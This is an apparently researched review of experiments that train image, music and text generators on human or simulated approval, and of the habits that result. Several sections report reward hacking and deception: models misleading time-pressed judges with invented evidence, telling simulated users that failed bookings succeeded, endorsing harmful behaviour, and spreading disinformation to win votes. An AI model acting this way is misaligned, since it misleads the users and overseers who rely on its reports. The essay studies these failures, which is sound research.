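Liu and colleagues built a reward model that scores pictures in the compressed form the generator uses internally. This avoided converting each one into a full image first and halved the memory needed for training. They trained the reward model on about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3, the dataset used to train HPSv3, and then used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium with a fast version of Flow-GRPO.

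PickScore, which played no part in the training, served as a check for overoptimisation. PickScore and the score used in training both rose at first. With longer training, PickScore stalled or fell, while the training score fluctuated or levelled off. By step 780, the generator sometimes added unrequested people to scenes, and it shifted towards an anime or illustrated look when the prompt did not specify realism. Measures that limit drift from the starting model delayed these problems.

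PickScore played much the same role here as the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it is only another reward model. The drop in its scores shows that two reward models disagreed about the new pictures, but not which one people would agree with. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings of the pictures.

Kao and colleagues saw something similar with HPSv3. They say standard reward models often overemphasise bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. In their example, the prompt asked for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps of training against HPSv3, the generator added a person, and the picture still got a high score. They don't report how often any of these features appeared, so the list is best treated as the impression of experienced observers.

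The reward models in the two studies have very different architectures but learned from the same collection of human choices, and unrequested people appeared under both. This suggests that the tendency comes from the data rather than from one network's design. The raters may have liked pictures with people in them, which would be rater bias wherever the prompt did not call for anyone. Alternatively, the generators that drew people most often may have been better in other ways, and the reward models may have learned to favor pictures with people as a result. Asking raters to choose between versions of the same scene with and without a person would separate these explanations.

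Liu and colleagues' generator drifted towards anime, while a different generator, trained on different votes in a later experiment, drifted towards photographs. If these changes reflected a universal taste, both generators should have moved the same way. The direction probably depends on who voted, which pictures they saw and what the generator already did well.

### Rewards made of written criteria

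A single score can hide a missing object, because a more beautiful picture can make up for it. One remedy is a rubric, or list of written criteria, which a vision-language model checks one by one. Kao and colleagues generate candidate criteria by asking a model to explain why people preferred one picture to another. They then fit a weight for each criterion to 256 human choices and drop the criteria that don't help predict those choices. The reward is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the vision-language model answers "yes" to each criterion.

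On UniGenBench++, a prompt-following benchmark, training Stable Diffusion 3.5-Medium against HPSv3 lowered its overall score on short prompts from 61.0 to 58.8. Training on a rubric learned from the same kind of data raised it to 62.7. The "style" score fell from 87.6 to 81.2 under HPSv3 and rose to 90.0 under the rubric. On a second benchmark, TIIF, HPSv3 raised the score from 65.3 to 68.8, and the rubric raised it to 71.6.

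Kao and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts. One picture came from the starting model, and the others came from versions trained with an ordinary reward model, an earlier kind of rubric, and the new method. People chose the new method's picture 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is good evidence that people liked the new method's pictures, at least for those 20 prompts. But it doesn't show whether people liked the drift, which would require comparing the ordinary reward model's pictures with the starting model's.

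A rubric can also inherit rater bias. Its weights come from human choices, so if people reliably choose dramatic lighting, a criterion for dramatic lighting will get a positive weight. But a developer can read that criterion and delete it, which nobody can do with a preference stored in a network's parameters.

### Five million public votes

Arena runs a public website where visitors compare pictures from two models without knowing which model made which. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. The votes cover more than 100 image models and run from April 2025 to June 2026. Most of the researchers work for Arena.

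They started from a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model and filtered out careless voters and poor prompts. During training, they randomly shifted each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% and added faint noise. They say this was to make the reward model less sensitive to low-level image statistics. If the picture that wins a vote is 2% brighter than the other, the random shifts often reverse that difference, so slightly higher brightness doesn't reliably predict which picture won.

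These changes can't stop the reward model from learning a real preference for vivid pictures. If voters choose strongly saturated images, a 5% shift leaves most of the difference in saturation in place. The researchers' comparisons don't include a reward model trained without the changes, so how much the changes helped is unknown.

The team then trained an open generator, FLUX.2-dev, against this reward model. Used alone, the reward model brought almost no overall benefit. Gemini 3.5 Flash, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's picture to the original's at most 50.7% of the time. The benefit was so small because, when Gemini judged each quality separately, the trained model's pictures did about as well as the original's on aesthetics but lost on faithfulness to the prompt, and lost more often as training went on. The generator was adding generic decoration and leaving out things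 specified in the prompt.

Ban and colleagues therefore added two kinds of written check. The first is a list of about 18 questions per prompt on whether the image contains the requested content. Using this check alone washed out detail, and the images won only 37% of comparisons. Using it with the reward model encouraged clutter, because extra objects make it easier to answer "yes". For example, when told to show children's toys only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

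The second check penalises such additions, but only for prompts that leave little room for them, such as a spaceship "with no background" rather than "Cat in red moccasins". Applying the check to every prompt flattened backgrounds that nobody had objected to, and the win rate was 60.5%, compared with 64.2% when the check was applied selectively.

### A veto on known tricks

Even with these checks, the trained generator learned ways to raise its score. The researchers examined 205 of its failures and found two recurring problems. It added garbled text to pictures that needed none, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style, such as that of the Swedish illustrator Elsa Beskow.

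The researchers wrote a detector for each habit and used it as a veto. Let z be a picture's preference score relative to the batch average. If a detector finds a fault, a positive z becomes zero and a negative z stays the same. A picture with garbled text and a z of 1.5 therefore gets no credit for its looks. Pictures get no bonus for avoiding a fault. When the researchers instead gave points for passing the detectors, the win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that the model had learned to exploit the bonus.

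The table gives the win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev according to two AI judges. Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Votes and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, plus the check on additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, plus the veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
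| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The veto alone made no measurable difference to the win rate, but it seems to be useful because it makes the generator fail on different prompts. The model trained with the veto had 234 clear losses and the model trained without it had 204, with only 92 in common. Averaging the two models' parameters gave a slightly better model than either. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

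More votes also helped, but with diminishing returns. With the first two checks in place, the win rate rose from 53.7% with a reward model trained on 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them. This resembles the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found with simulated raters.

The same method made an even bigger difference for Ideogram 4, a stronger generator. Training it on votes, with an extra reward for rendering text correctly, produced pictures that Gemini preferred to the original model's only 26.6% of the time. Adding both written checks raised this to 55.3%.

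### What the public vote can test

Finally, Ban and colleagues entered their models in Arena's live vote, by far the largest human test in any of these studies. FLUX.2-dev rose 69 points, from 1,133 to 1,202. On the Elo scale, that means voters would choose the new model's picture over the original's about 60% of the time. Ideogram 4 rose 19.5 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 53%, and became the highest-rated open model on the list.

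These results show that voters liked the finished models, but not whether the raters were biased, because visitors to the same website supplied the votes for both training and testing. Ziegler and colleagues noted this limitation in their work on summaries.

The researchers also entered only models trained with the written checks in the public vote. Including the model trained on votes alone would have helped to explain the decoration and missing objects in its pictures. If voters had liked the pictures, these flaws would reflect what voters reward, perhaps because they don't compare each picture closely with the prompt. Otherwise, the reward model would be at fault. The evidence against the model trained on votes alone comes from AI judges, who disagree about how bad it is.

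Some of the faults don't depend on taste. A picture fails to follow part of the prompt if it leaves out a requested object, or if it is a photograph when the prompt asked for a storybook drawing, even if many people enjoy it. There is no such standard for brightness, saturation, or unrequested people in loosely described scenes. Only having people compare pictures that are otherwise alike could show whether they want these features.

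### Music

The evidence for music is much thinner. The best-known experiment is Google's *MusicRL* (2024). Google released an earlier music generator, MusicLM, to the public and collected about 300,000 user choices between pairs of clips. It trained a reward model on these choices, then used that model to adjust the generator through reinforcement learning.

In listening tests, people preferred the adjusted model to the original. They liked a third version even more, which also used rewards for audio quality and for matching the prompt. The researchers concluded that those two qualities explain only part of what listeners prefer. The rest could include musical merit, familiarity or a catchy opening, but an overall preference for one clip over another doesn't show which of these influenced the listener.

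Grötschla and colleagues (2025) studied how well automatic measures of generated music agree with listeners. They collected about 15,000 comparisons from some 2,500 people, covering songs from 12 generators. Researchers can use these comparisons to test a measure before anyone uses it as a reward. But the comparisons record opinions of finished systems that differ in data, design and training all at once, so they can't show whether training on approval made any musical habit more common.

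Music also takes time to judge. A viewer can see a stray figure in a picture at once, but a listener has to hear a whole song to notice that its chorus never changes, and several songs to notice that they all build to the same climax. Listeners choosing between short clips would miss both flaws. A useful experiment would train a generator on their choices, count how often particular chord sequences, tempos and endings appeared before and after training, and then ask listeners to compare versions of a song that differ in only one of these features.

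## Training experiments with text: ratings, user feedback and sales

Researchers can train a language model on approval and then measure something the training did not reward, such as the variety of its stories or the truth of its answers. Testing the same model before and after training gives better evidence of cause than comparing finished products. But most of these experiments use another model in place of human readers at some stage, so the results depend on how closely that model's responses match people's.

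### Rewarding creative answers

In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) tried to make models more original by rewarding originality directly. They started with more than 200,000 responses that people had written for psychologists' creativity tests, such as new uses for a rope or endings for an unfinished sentence. At least two raters had scored each response for creativity.

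The researchers built 42,058 training pairs from the English responses, treating the response with the higher creativity score in each pair as the chosen one. They kept only responses on which the raters fully agreed, which makes the data cleaner but removes the cases where tastes differ. Fewer than 4% of the pairs are stories, and none are poems.

The method is direct preference optimization with a weight on each pair:

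loss for a pair = (λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality) × usual loss

All four scores describe the chosen response and run from 0 to 1. Diversity is the response's average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the same prompt. Novelty depends on how widely the meanings of the response's words are spread, compared with those other responses. Surprise measures how improbable the text is under a separate language model, and quality is the score from an existing reward model. The λs weight each score. If only surprise is used, a pair whose chosen response scores 0.9 counts nine times as much as one whose chosen response scores 0.1.

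The weights can't turn a rejected response into a chosen one, so if raters pick the conventional answer, the model still learns from their choice, though less strongly.

The researchers applied the method to two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In automatic tests, each version did best on the quality it had been weighted towards. This result is partly circular, because the same formulas produced both the weights and the test scores. Even without the weights, ordinary preference training on these pairs produced models that beat GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creativity measures. So preference training need not make writing more conventional. The effect probably depends on the question that raters answer, and it may also depend on people having written all the examples.

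One prompt was to finish the sentence "At a sleepover we ...". GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all wrote about a pillow or blanket fort. The version weighted towards surprise wrote "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland."

Fifteen people in the United States then made 320 comparisons, picking the more creative of two sentence endings. The version weighted towards all three of novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four models it was compared with, including GPT-4o and the original Llama. A version that also used the quality score did slightly worse. Participants saw only the four endings per prompt with the highest automatic creativity scores, out of 16 from each model, so the test compared the models' best outputs rather than their typical ones. It covered only four prompts, and participants judged which ending was more creative, not which they would rather read.

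The researchers also noticed that the new models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even when the prompt didn't ask for it. They report this as an impression and give no count. The cause could be that about 1% of the training pairs came from a test that asks people to invent ways of taking revenge, and rewarding unexpected text may also reward shocking text.

### Asking a different question, or different people

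People can prefer one poem while judging another more original. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had people judge poems from base models and finished chatbots. A base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but the most preferred poem in only one. Preference correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Training a model on people's preferences could therefore steer it away from the poems they find more original.

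Which style training favors also depends on who is choosing. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared experts and lay readers, much like the earlier experiment with imitations of award-winning authors. When the AI passages came from ordinary prompting, experts preferred the human-written passage for quality 82.7% of the time, and lay readers 44.0%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the human style's reward is 1.56 higher than the AI style's based on the experts' choices, and 0.24 lower based on the lay readers'. Even at β = 1, training on the experts' choices would multiply the odds of the human style by 4.8, while training on the lay readers' would multiply them by 0.8.

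Nobody ran that training, so these are only predictions from the formula. As in the earlier experiment, fine-tuning on authors' books made both experts and lay readers more likely to choose the AI text. Experts then chose the human passage about 38% of the time, and lay readers 31%.

Other work suggests that experts and other readers respond to partly different qualities. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled readers' choices in five public datasets and found distinct reader profiles that correlated strongly with expertise. Readers in the mostly expert profile put more weight on how themes were developed and on expressive style. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), both experts and crowd-workers tended to prefer text that a language model scored as novel, but only the crowd-workers' choices also followed the model's scores for whether expressions made sense in context.

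These studies vary who judges the finished writing but don't test the effect of changing whose ratings train the model. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same pairs of stories. Experts would choose the story they prefer in each pair for one copy, and lay readers would do so for the other. Both groups would then judge what each copy writes.

### When every story turned galactic

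Training on story ratings can spread a writing habit far beyond the subjects it suits. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model that had already been through post-training, using a story reward model that Fein and colleagues had built from Reddit votes.

Predicted approval rose throughout the 200 training steps. The model's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9, then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all of the model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

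Few readers would want that word in a story about a divorce. Perhaps the forum's readers like science fiction, and the reward model learned to score its vocabulary highly on every subject. The readers would then really have this taste, but the reward model would be wrong to apply it to other subjects. Researchers could test this by asking people to compare a story with and without its galactic elements.

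In a parallel experiment, the researchers trained a counselling model on the preferences of clinical psychologists. Its benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, while the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Using expert raters didn't prevent the problem, perhaps because, as with stock endings, a rater can't see repetition across replies in a single comparison.

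To counter such habits, Baldo and colleagues look for them during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores and checks for suspicious patterns in the ones that training is about to reinforce. It can then write a new penalty, and a third model checks every later output against the list of penalties. Each match lowers the reward by 0.5 points.

With the penalties, the final story score was 60.5, compared with 54.8 without them, although predicted approval was lower. In counselling, replies contained fewer than two of the listed patterns on average with the penalties and more than four without them. But a habit could still grow if no penalty covered it, and "Okay" spread just as it had in the ordinary run until an explicit penalty was added. Retraining the reward model on the habits already found did not prevent reward hacking either.

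Both benchmarks estimate quality automatically and may have the same biases as the model that writes the penalties. The counts of "galactic" and "Okay" don't have this weakness.

### Better judges, worse teachers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, also started from Reddit votes. They trained a large judge model on 21,000 pairs of stories and used it as the reference, much as Gao and colleagues had used their gold model. Smaller judge models learned to copy its choices. These smaller judges then chose one story from each pair of new stories, and a story-writing model trained on their choices.

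In one run, the writer's rating from its own small judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. At these Elo ratings, the small judge would pick the later version's story over the earlier version's about 72% of the time, while the reference judge would pick the earlier version's about 85% of the time.

Some of the small judges reasoned in writing before choosing, and others answered at once. The reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often on stories by people, but in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered at once trained the writer with the higher peak rating from the reference. A reasoning judge that agreed with the reference 79% of the time also trained a better writer than a later version that agreed 82% of the time. Accuracy on human stories was therefore a poor guide to how well a judge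 would train a writer. This may be because the judges had to compare machine-written stories that kept changing during training, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

The two kinds of judge had also been trained by different methods, so the written reasoning may not be the cause. The researchers had another AI judge compare 80 pairs of stories from the best versions. It chose the story by the writer trained without reasoning in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm the ranking.

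A high rating didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a writer's highest-rated version shared the same opening line.

But stronger optimisation wasn't always harmful. When the researchers made the drift penalty 50 times weaker, the best reference rating rose from 357 to 1,122. Those runs were fairly short, and none of the results came from people reading the new stories.

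Other tests of story reward models help explain why training on them is risky. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared pieces of writing matched on grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models predicted people's preferences only 52.7% of the time, while those that wrote out their reasoning reached 81.8%. Raychev and colleagues' results give reason not to assume that training on the reasoning models would produce better writing. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that current reward models often favoured machine-written stories over human ones. A generator trained on such a model is rewarded for keeping the habits it already has.

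An imperfect reward model can still be useful. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a story-writing model with a reward model that matched people's judgments of creativity 68% of the time. The paper reports that the resulting stories were better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### Convincing a judge who is short of time

Factual tasks have an answer key, so researchers can count how often people approve wrong answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this for reading comprehension and programming.

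In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it with one of two reward models, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbot answers. Then 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.

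In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests. The researchers had too few human ratings for a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests. They chose this reward because the students in a pilot study had relied on simple tests.

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but approval rose.

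| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges' error rate was 58.5%, worse than random guessing. They had not become careless. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. They also earned more for correct decisions.

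The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer functions, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less and became more accurate. The choice of reward therefore mattered, and the training software was not the problem.

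### A disputed experiment

Other researchers later examined the published code and found that the reading model had seen only a short excerpt from the start of each passage during training. They had GPT-4o check whether these excerpts contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that 86–88% did not. The reward models had not seen the passages at all. Because the reading model could seldom work out the right answer and the reward models could not check it, there was almost nothing left to reward except persuasive writing.

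In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that students struggled to read.

The critics reran the reading experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the complete passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70% during training, and the original pattern of rising reward without better answers disappeared.

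The shortened passages can't be the whole explanation, though. When the critics used them again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the revised instructions must also have made a difference, but the rerun didn't test the two separately.

The original team replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They also said that cutting off long inputs is common in training software. But their paper presented the setup as standard and did not mention either choice.

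The human results remain valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, because the critics did not repeat the tests with people. Those models became better at getting experienced judges to accept wrong outputs. But the study no longer supports the claim that ordinary training on approval will usually have this effect. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that training makes errors more persuasive when the reward doesn't distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones and the model can't find the correct ones.

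The rerun did not test whether a model that is right 70% of the time could still be more convincing when it is wrong, and only human judges could measure that. The critics also did not rerun the programming experiment, where the flaws were less severe.

### Training for longer conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine and colleagues, 2023) describes an early public experiment that used engagement as an approval signal on Chai, an app where people chat with artificial characters for entertainment.

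The researchers automatically collected signs of interest from users' behaviour and trained a reward model on them. The app then generated several candidate replies and discarded those the reward model scored low. This is a form of best-of-N sampling, so it didn't change the generator. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who returned rose by more than 30%.

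The generator was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose replies were often dull or confused by later standards. Much of the gain may have come from removing those replies. The results show that a reward model can learn what keeps real people talking, but people may talk longer because a character is more entertaining or because it makes it hard to leave. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to examine the selected replies or ask users later whether they were glad they had spent the time.

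### Users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for harmful effects of training on user feedback. Exposing vulnerable people to a manipulative chatbot would be unethical, so they had a language model play the users and give the ratings. They trained a small Llama model on this feedback in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking assistance.

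The model reliably learned to deceive or manipulate simulated users when doing so earned better ratings. For example, it told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged harmful behaviour that users wanted it to endorse.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them and treated the others appropriately. The theory of ideal training predicts this, because it applies to each prompt separately. If one kind of user rates bad advice highly and everyone else rates it poorly, training makes it more common only in conversations that resemble those with the first kind of user. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would expect about two to involve a vulnerable user.

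Williams and colleagues tried to remedy the problem by adding ordinary safety training and by using other language models to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

Thumbs-up data has also been used to train at least one released product, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. But the researchers chose the 2% used in the experiment, and it is not an estimate of how many people would reward harmful advice.

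### Winning customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied language models competing for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and a simulated audience chose between rival versions. El and Zou then trained the models on the audience's choices and reasons. The table gives the main results.

| Setting | Gain in approval | Rise in unwanted content |
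|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These changes occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The largest figure, 188.6%, is a relative increase, so it does not by itself show how common the disinformation was. If 2% of posts had contained it at the start, the share would have risen to about 6%.

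Training can spread falsehoods even if the audience doesn't like falsehoods. A pitch that gives a precise battery life sounds better than one that calls the battery good, and a model without the figure can invent one. If invented details appear more often in winning pitches than in losing ones, training makes them more common, as with the cliché in well-plotted stories. It can also spread inflammatory language in this way, if such language tends to appear in livelier posts.

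Populist rhetoric is harder to count as a flaw than an invented battery life, which is wrong whether or not it sells the product. A politician can attack a powerful elite without saying anything false, and some voters want politicians to do that.

### What simulated audiences can establish

A simulated audience is, in effect, another reward model. Researchers can use one to study what a generator learns when its audience behaves in a known way, and they can change one feature of that audience at a time. Williams and colleagues, for example, could vary the share of susceptible users between runs, which no company could do with its customers.

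These experiments used simulated people, so they don't show how often real people would behave that way. A language model playing a shopper may itself have been trained on human approval, and so may reward fluent or agreeable text. It has no money at stake, and it can't return a disappointing product or warn a friend. Real voters, unlike the simulated ones, hear the opponent's reply. The experiments overstate the incentive to deceive if simulated people are easier to fool than real ones, and understate it if they are harder to fool, for instance because they read every word of an advertisement that most people would skim.

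The evidence about real people is strong enough to take the simulations seriously. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to replies that wrongly took their side, and Irvine and colleagues changed how long real users talked. But neither study trained a model on rewards from people and then measured a rise in falsehood.

Wen and colleagues came closest, by training on stand-ins for people and then testing the result on people. The same design would suit El and Zou's sales task. Real shoppers could choose between products using pitches written before and after training, and could check the product details if they wanted to. Following up a month later would show whether the pitches written after training led to more returns.

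## Released models: recurring habits and their traced causes

Experiments show how training on approval can change a model under known conditions. A released model has gone through many kinds of training, and its developer rarely publishes the data. Anyone can count the habits in its output, but tracing a habit to its cause usually requires the training data or an explanation from the developer.

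### A million poems from 16 models

In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) asked two models from different developers, OLMo 3.1 and Llama 3.2, for a haiku about incarceration. One began "Cold stone walls confine" and the other "Cold steel walls confine".

The researchers combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had each of 19 models write a request for every combination, so that no single wording would shape the results. Sixteen open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered all the requests, producing about 1.13 million poems.

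Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other favourite words and phrases were specific to one model family. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models began 17% of their poems with "In twilight's hush". Nobody had asked for titles, but 1,219 poems by 11 models were called "The Weight of Light".

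The models can produce far more words and rhymes than they habitually use. Even the least varied model produced 9,817 different pairs of rhyming words within two lines of each other. But the most common 1% of each model's pairs made up between 31% and 50% of its rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. This fits the typicality account, in which training makes some outputs rare without erasing them, but it would also fit most other accounts of the narrowing.

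The gap between models and people is probably smaller than it looks from those figures. The human collection had only 1,442 poems, while each model's had about 70,000. A bigger collection contains more of the rare pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers more of the total. If the second most common item appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the top 1% covers 39% of the total when there are 1,000 different items and 62% when there are 100,000. Comparing the human poems with 1,442 poems drawn at random from each model would be fairer.

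The audit covers only finished models, so it can't show which stage of training produced a habit. But if "plea" were common because human raters in general like it, it should have spread to other families too. Something particular to Gemma's data or training is a more likely cause. "Light" could be common because of shared taste, shared data, or because poets of every kind write about light.

*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from different providers use em dashes at very different rates, and that Llama models didn't use them at all in its tests. The paper attributes the differences to post-training but acknowledges that providers also differ in their example answers, default instructions and much else, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

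### The same few names

Models show an even narrower habit in how they name fictional characters. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five objects or ideas, given as pictures or words. The researchers extracted 88,919 characters from the stories and counted their proper names.

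Their main measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from one model's stories share a name. If name i appears cᵢ times among N named characters, then

chance of a shared name = Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

With ordinary prompts the average was 7.3%, and a typical model gave its most frequent name to about a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the top five names in all four languages. Leo is also the top name in the French birth register, but the models used it far more often than parents do, giving it to 16.6% of the characters in the French stories, compared with 0.7% of the babies in the register.

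The researchers then tried several changes to the prompt. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names made no significant difference, and repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models. Three other methods worked better.

| Method | Chance of a shared name | English names found in a US register |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban the model's 20 favourite names | 1.6% | 20% |
| Leave blanks, then ask for five sets of names with probabilities | 0.8% | 43% |
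| The same, rejecting names that have become common | 0.4% | 44% |

The banned-word list removed more than three quarters of the repetition, though partly by pushing models towards invented names. The paper's summary is therefore too harsh in stating that such lists "do not remove slop" because new favourites replace the old ones, as when Gemma began using Hemlock.

The third method adapts verbalized sampling. It removed 89% of the repetition without a list of forbidden names, so the models could already produce other plausible names. Leaving blanks for the names doesn't fully explain the reduction, because Elara was still the top name for 8 of the 19 models compared when they filled the blanks with a single set of names.

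Human readers didn't clearly object to the usual names. Three people, including the paper's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. In 12 comparisons between the strictest method and ordinary prompting, they found the names more natural under the strictest method in 6 and under ordinary prompting in 2, with 4 ties. These are too few comparisons to rule out chance. Readers who compare two stories at a time can also easily miss repeated names, just as they can miss stock endings.

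Mozo Quesada and colleagues attribute the narrowing to post-training and to raters' preference for the familiar, but they took this explanation from earlier papers and did not test it. Another team has looked for these names in the training data.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked each of four models for a story, using five slightly different prompts 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of OLMo 3. Of the 20,000 stories, 51% contained the word "lighthouse" and 27% had a character named Elias. The researchers picked out 11 core words, including "lighthouse", "Elias", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", and at least one of the 11 appeared in 88.3% of the stories.

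The words are rare in ordinary fiction. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021. It was also rare in the web pages from OLMo 3's first stage of training, even in those that a classifier marked as fiction.

OLMo 3's developers publish their post-training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search that too. Of the 78,958 stories they found, only 3,053 (about 4%) contained a core word. Most of the others were very different from the stories OLMo 3 writes. They included a lot of fan fiction, crude jokes and adult material.

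| Stage of post-training | Stories | Stories with a core word |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preference training | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

More than two thirds of the stories with core words were in the supervised fine-tuning data, so OLMo 3 could have learned these words from about 2,000 examples before any training on approval signals. This is a good reason not to attribute every stock phrase to approval training.

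In the same table, core words are more common in the later stages, which is some evidence that preference training may have strengthened a habit that imitation introduced. However, the later stages also draw on different sources, and the rate varies greatly between sources. It is 20% in one set of prompts with multiple constraints and about 3% in stories derived from WildChat, a collection of logged ChatGPT conversations.

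More could be learned from the preference data, because Hamilton and Mimno counted core words only in the chosen answers. The choices directly push a model towards lighthouses if the rejected stories mention them less often than the chosen ones do, but not if both mention them equally often. Anyone could make this comparison, since the data is public.

The jump from 4% to 88% may also overstate the real change. Many stories in the training data were written for requests that specified characters or plots, while the researchers asked only for a story. Lighthouse stories were concentrated among the generic ones, so the fairest comparison would be with responses to equally bare requests.

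Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves a small stock of harmless stories to draw on. Lighthouses would then spread because they rarely appear in anything objectionable, much as a cliché can spread because it appears in well-plotted stories. They leave testing this to future work. The most direct test would be to retrain OLMo 3 without the 3,053 stories and see whether Elias disappears.

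### The goblins in ChatGPT

Usually only the developer of a commercial model can look for the cause of a recurring habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search in unusual detail.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The investigators weren't especially worried at that point.

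Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time there was a pattern in where they appeared. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy", whose instructions told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in all other replies.

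The instructions partly explained this, since a playful model might well mention goblins. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared the model's outputs for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

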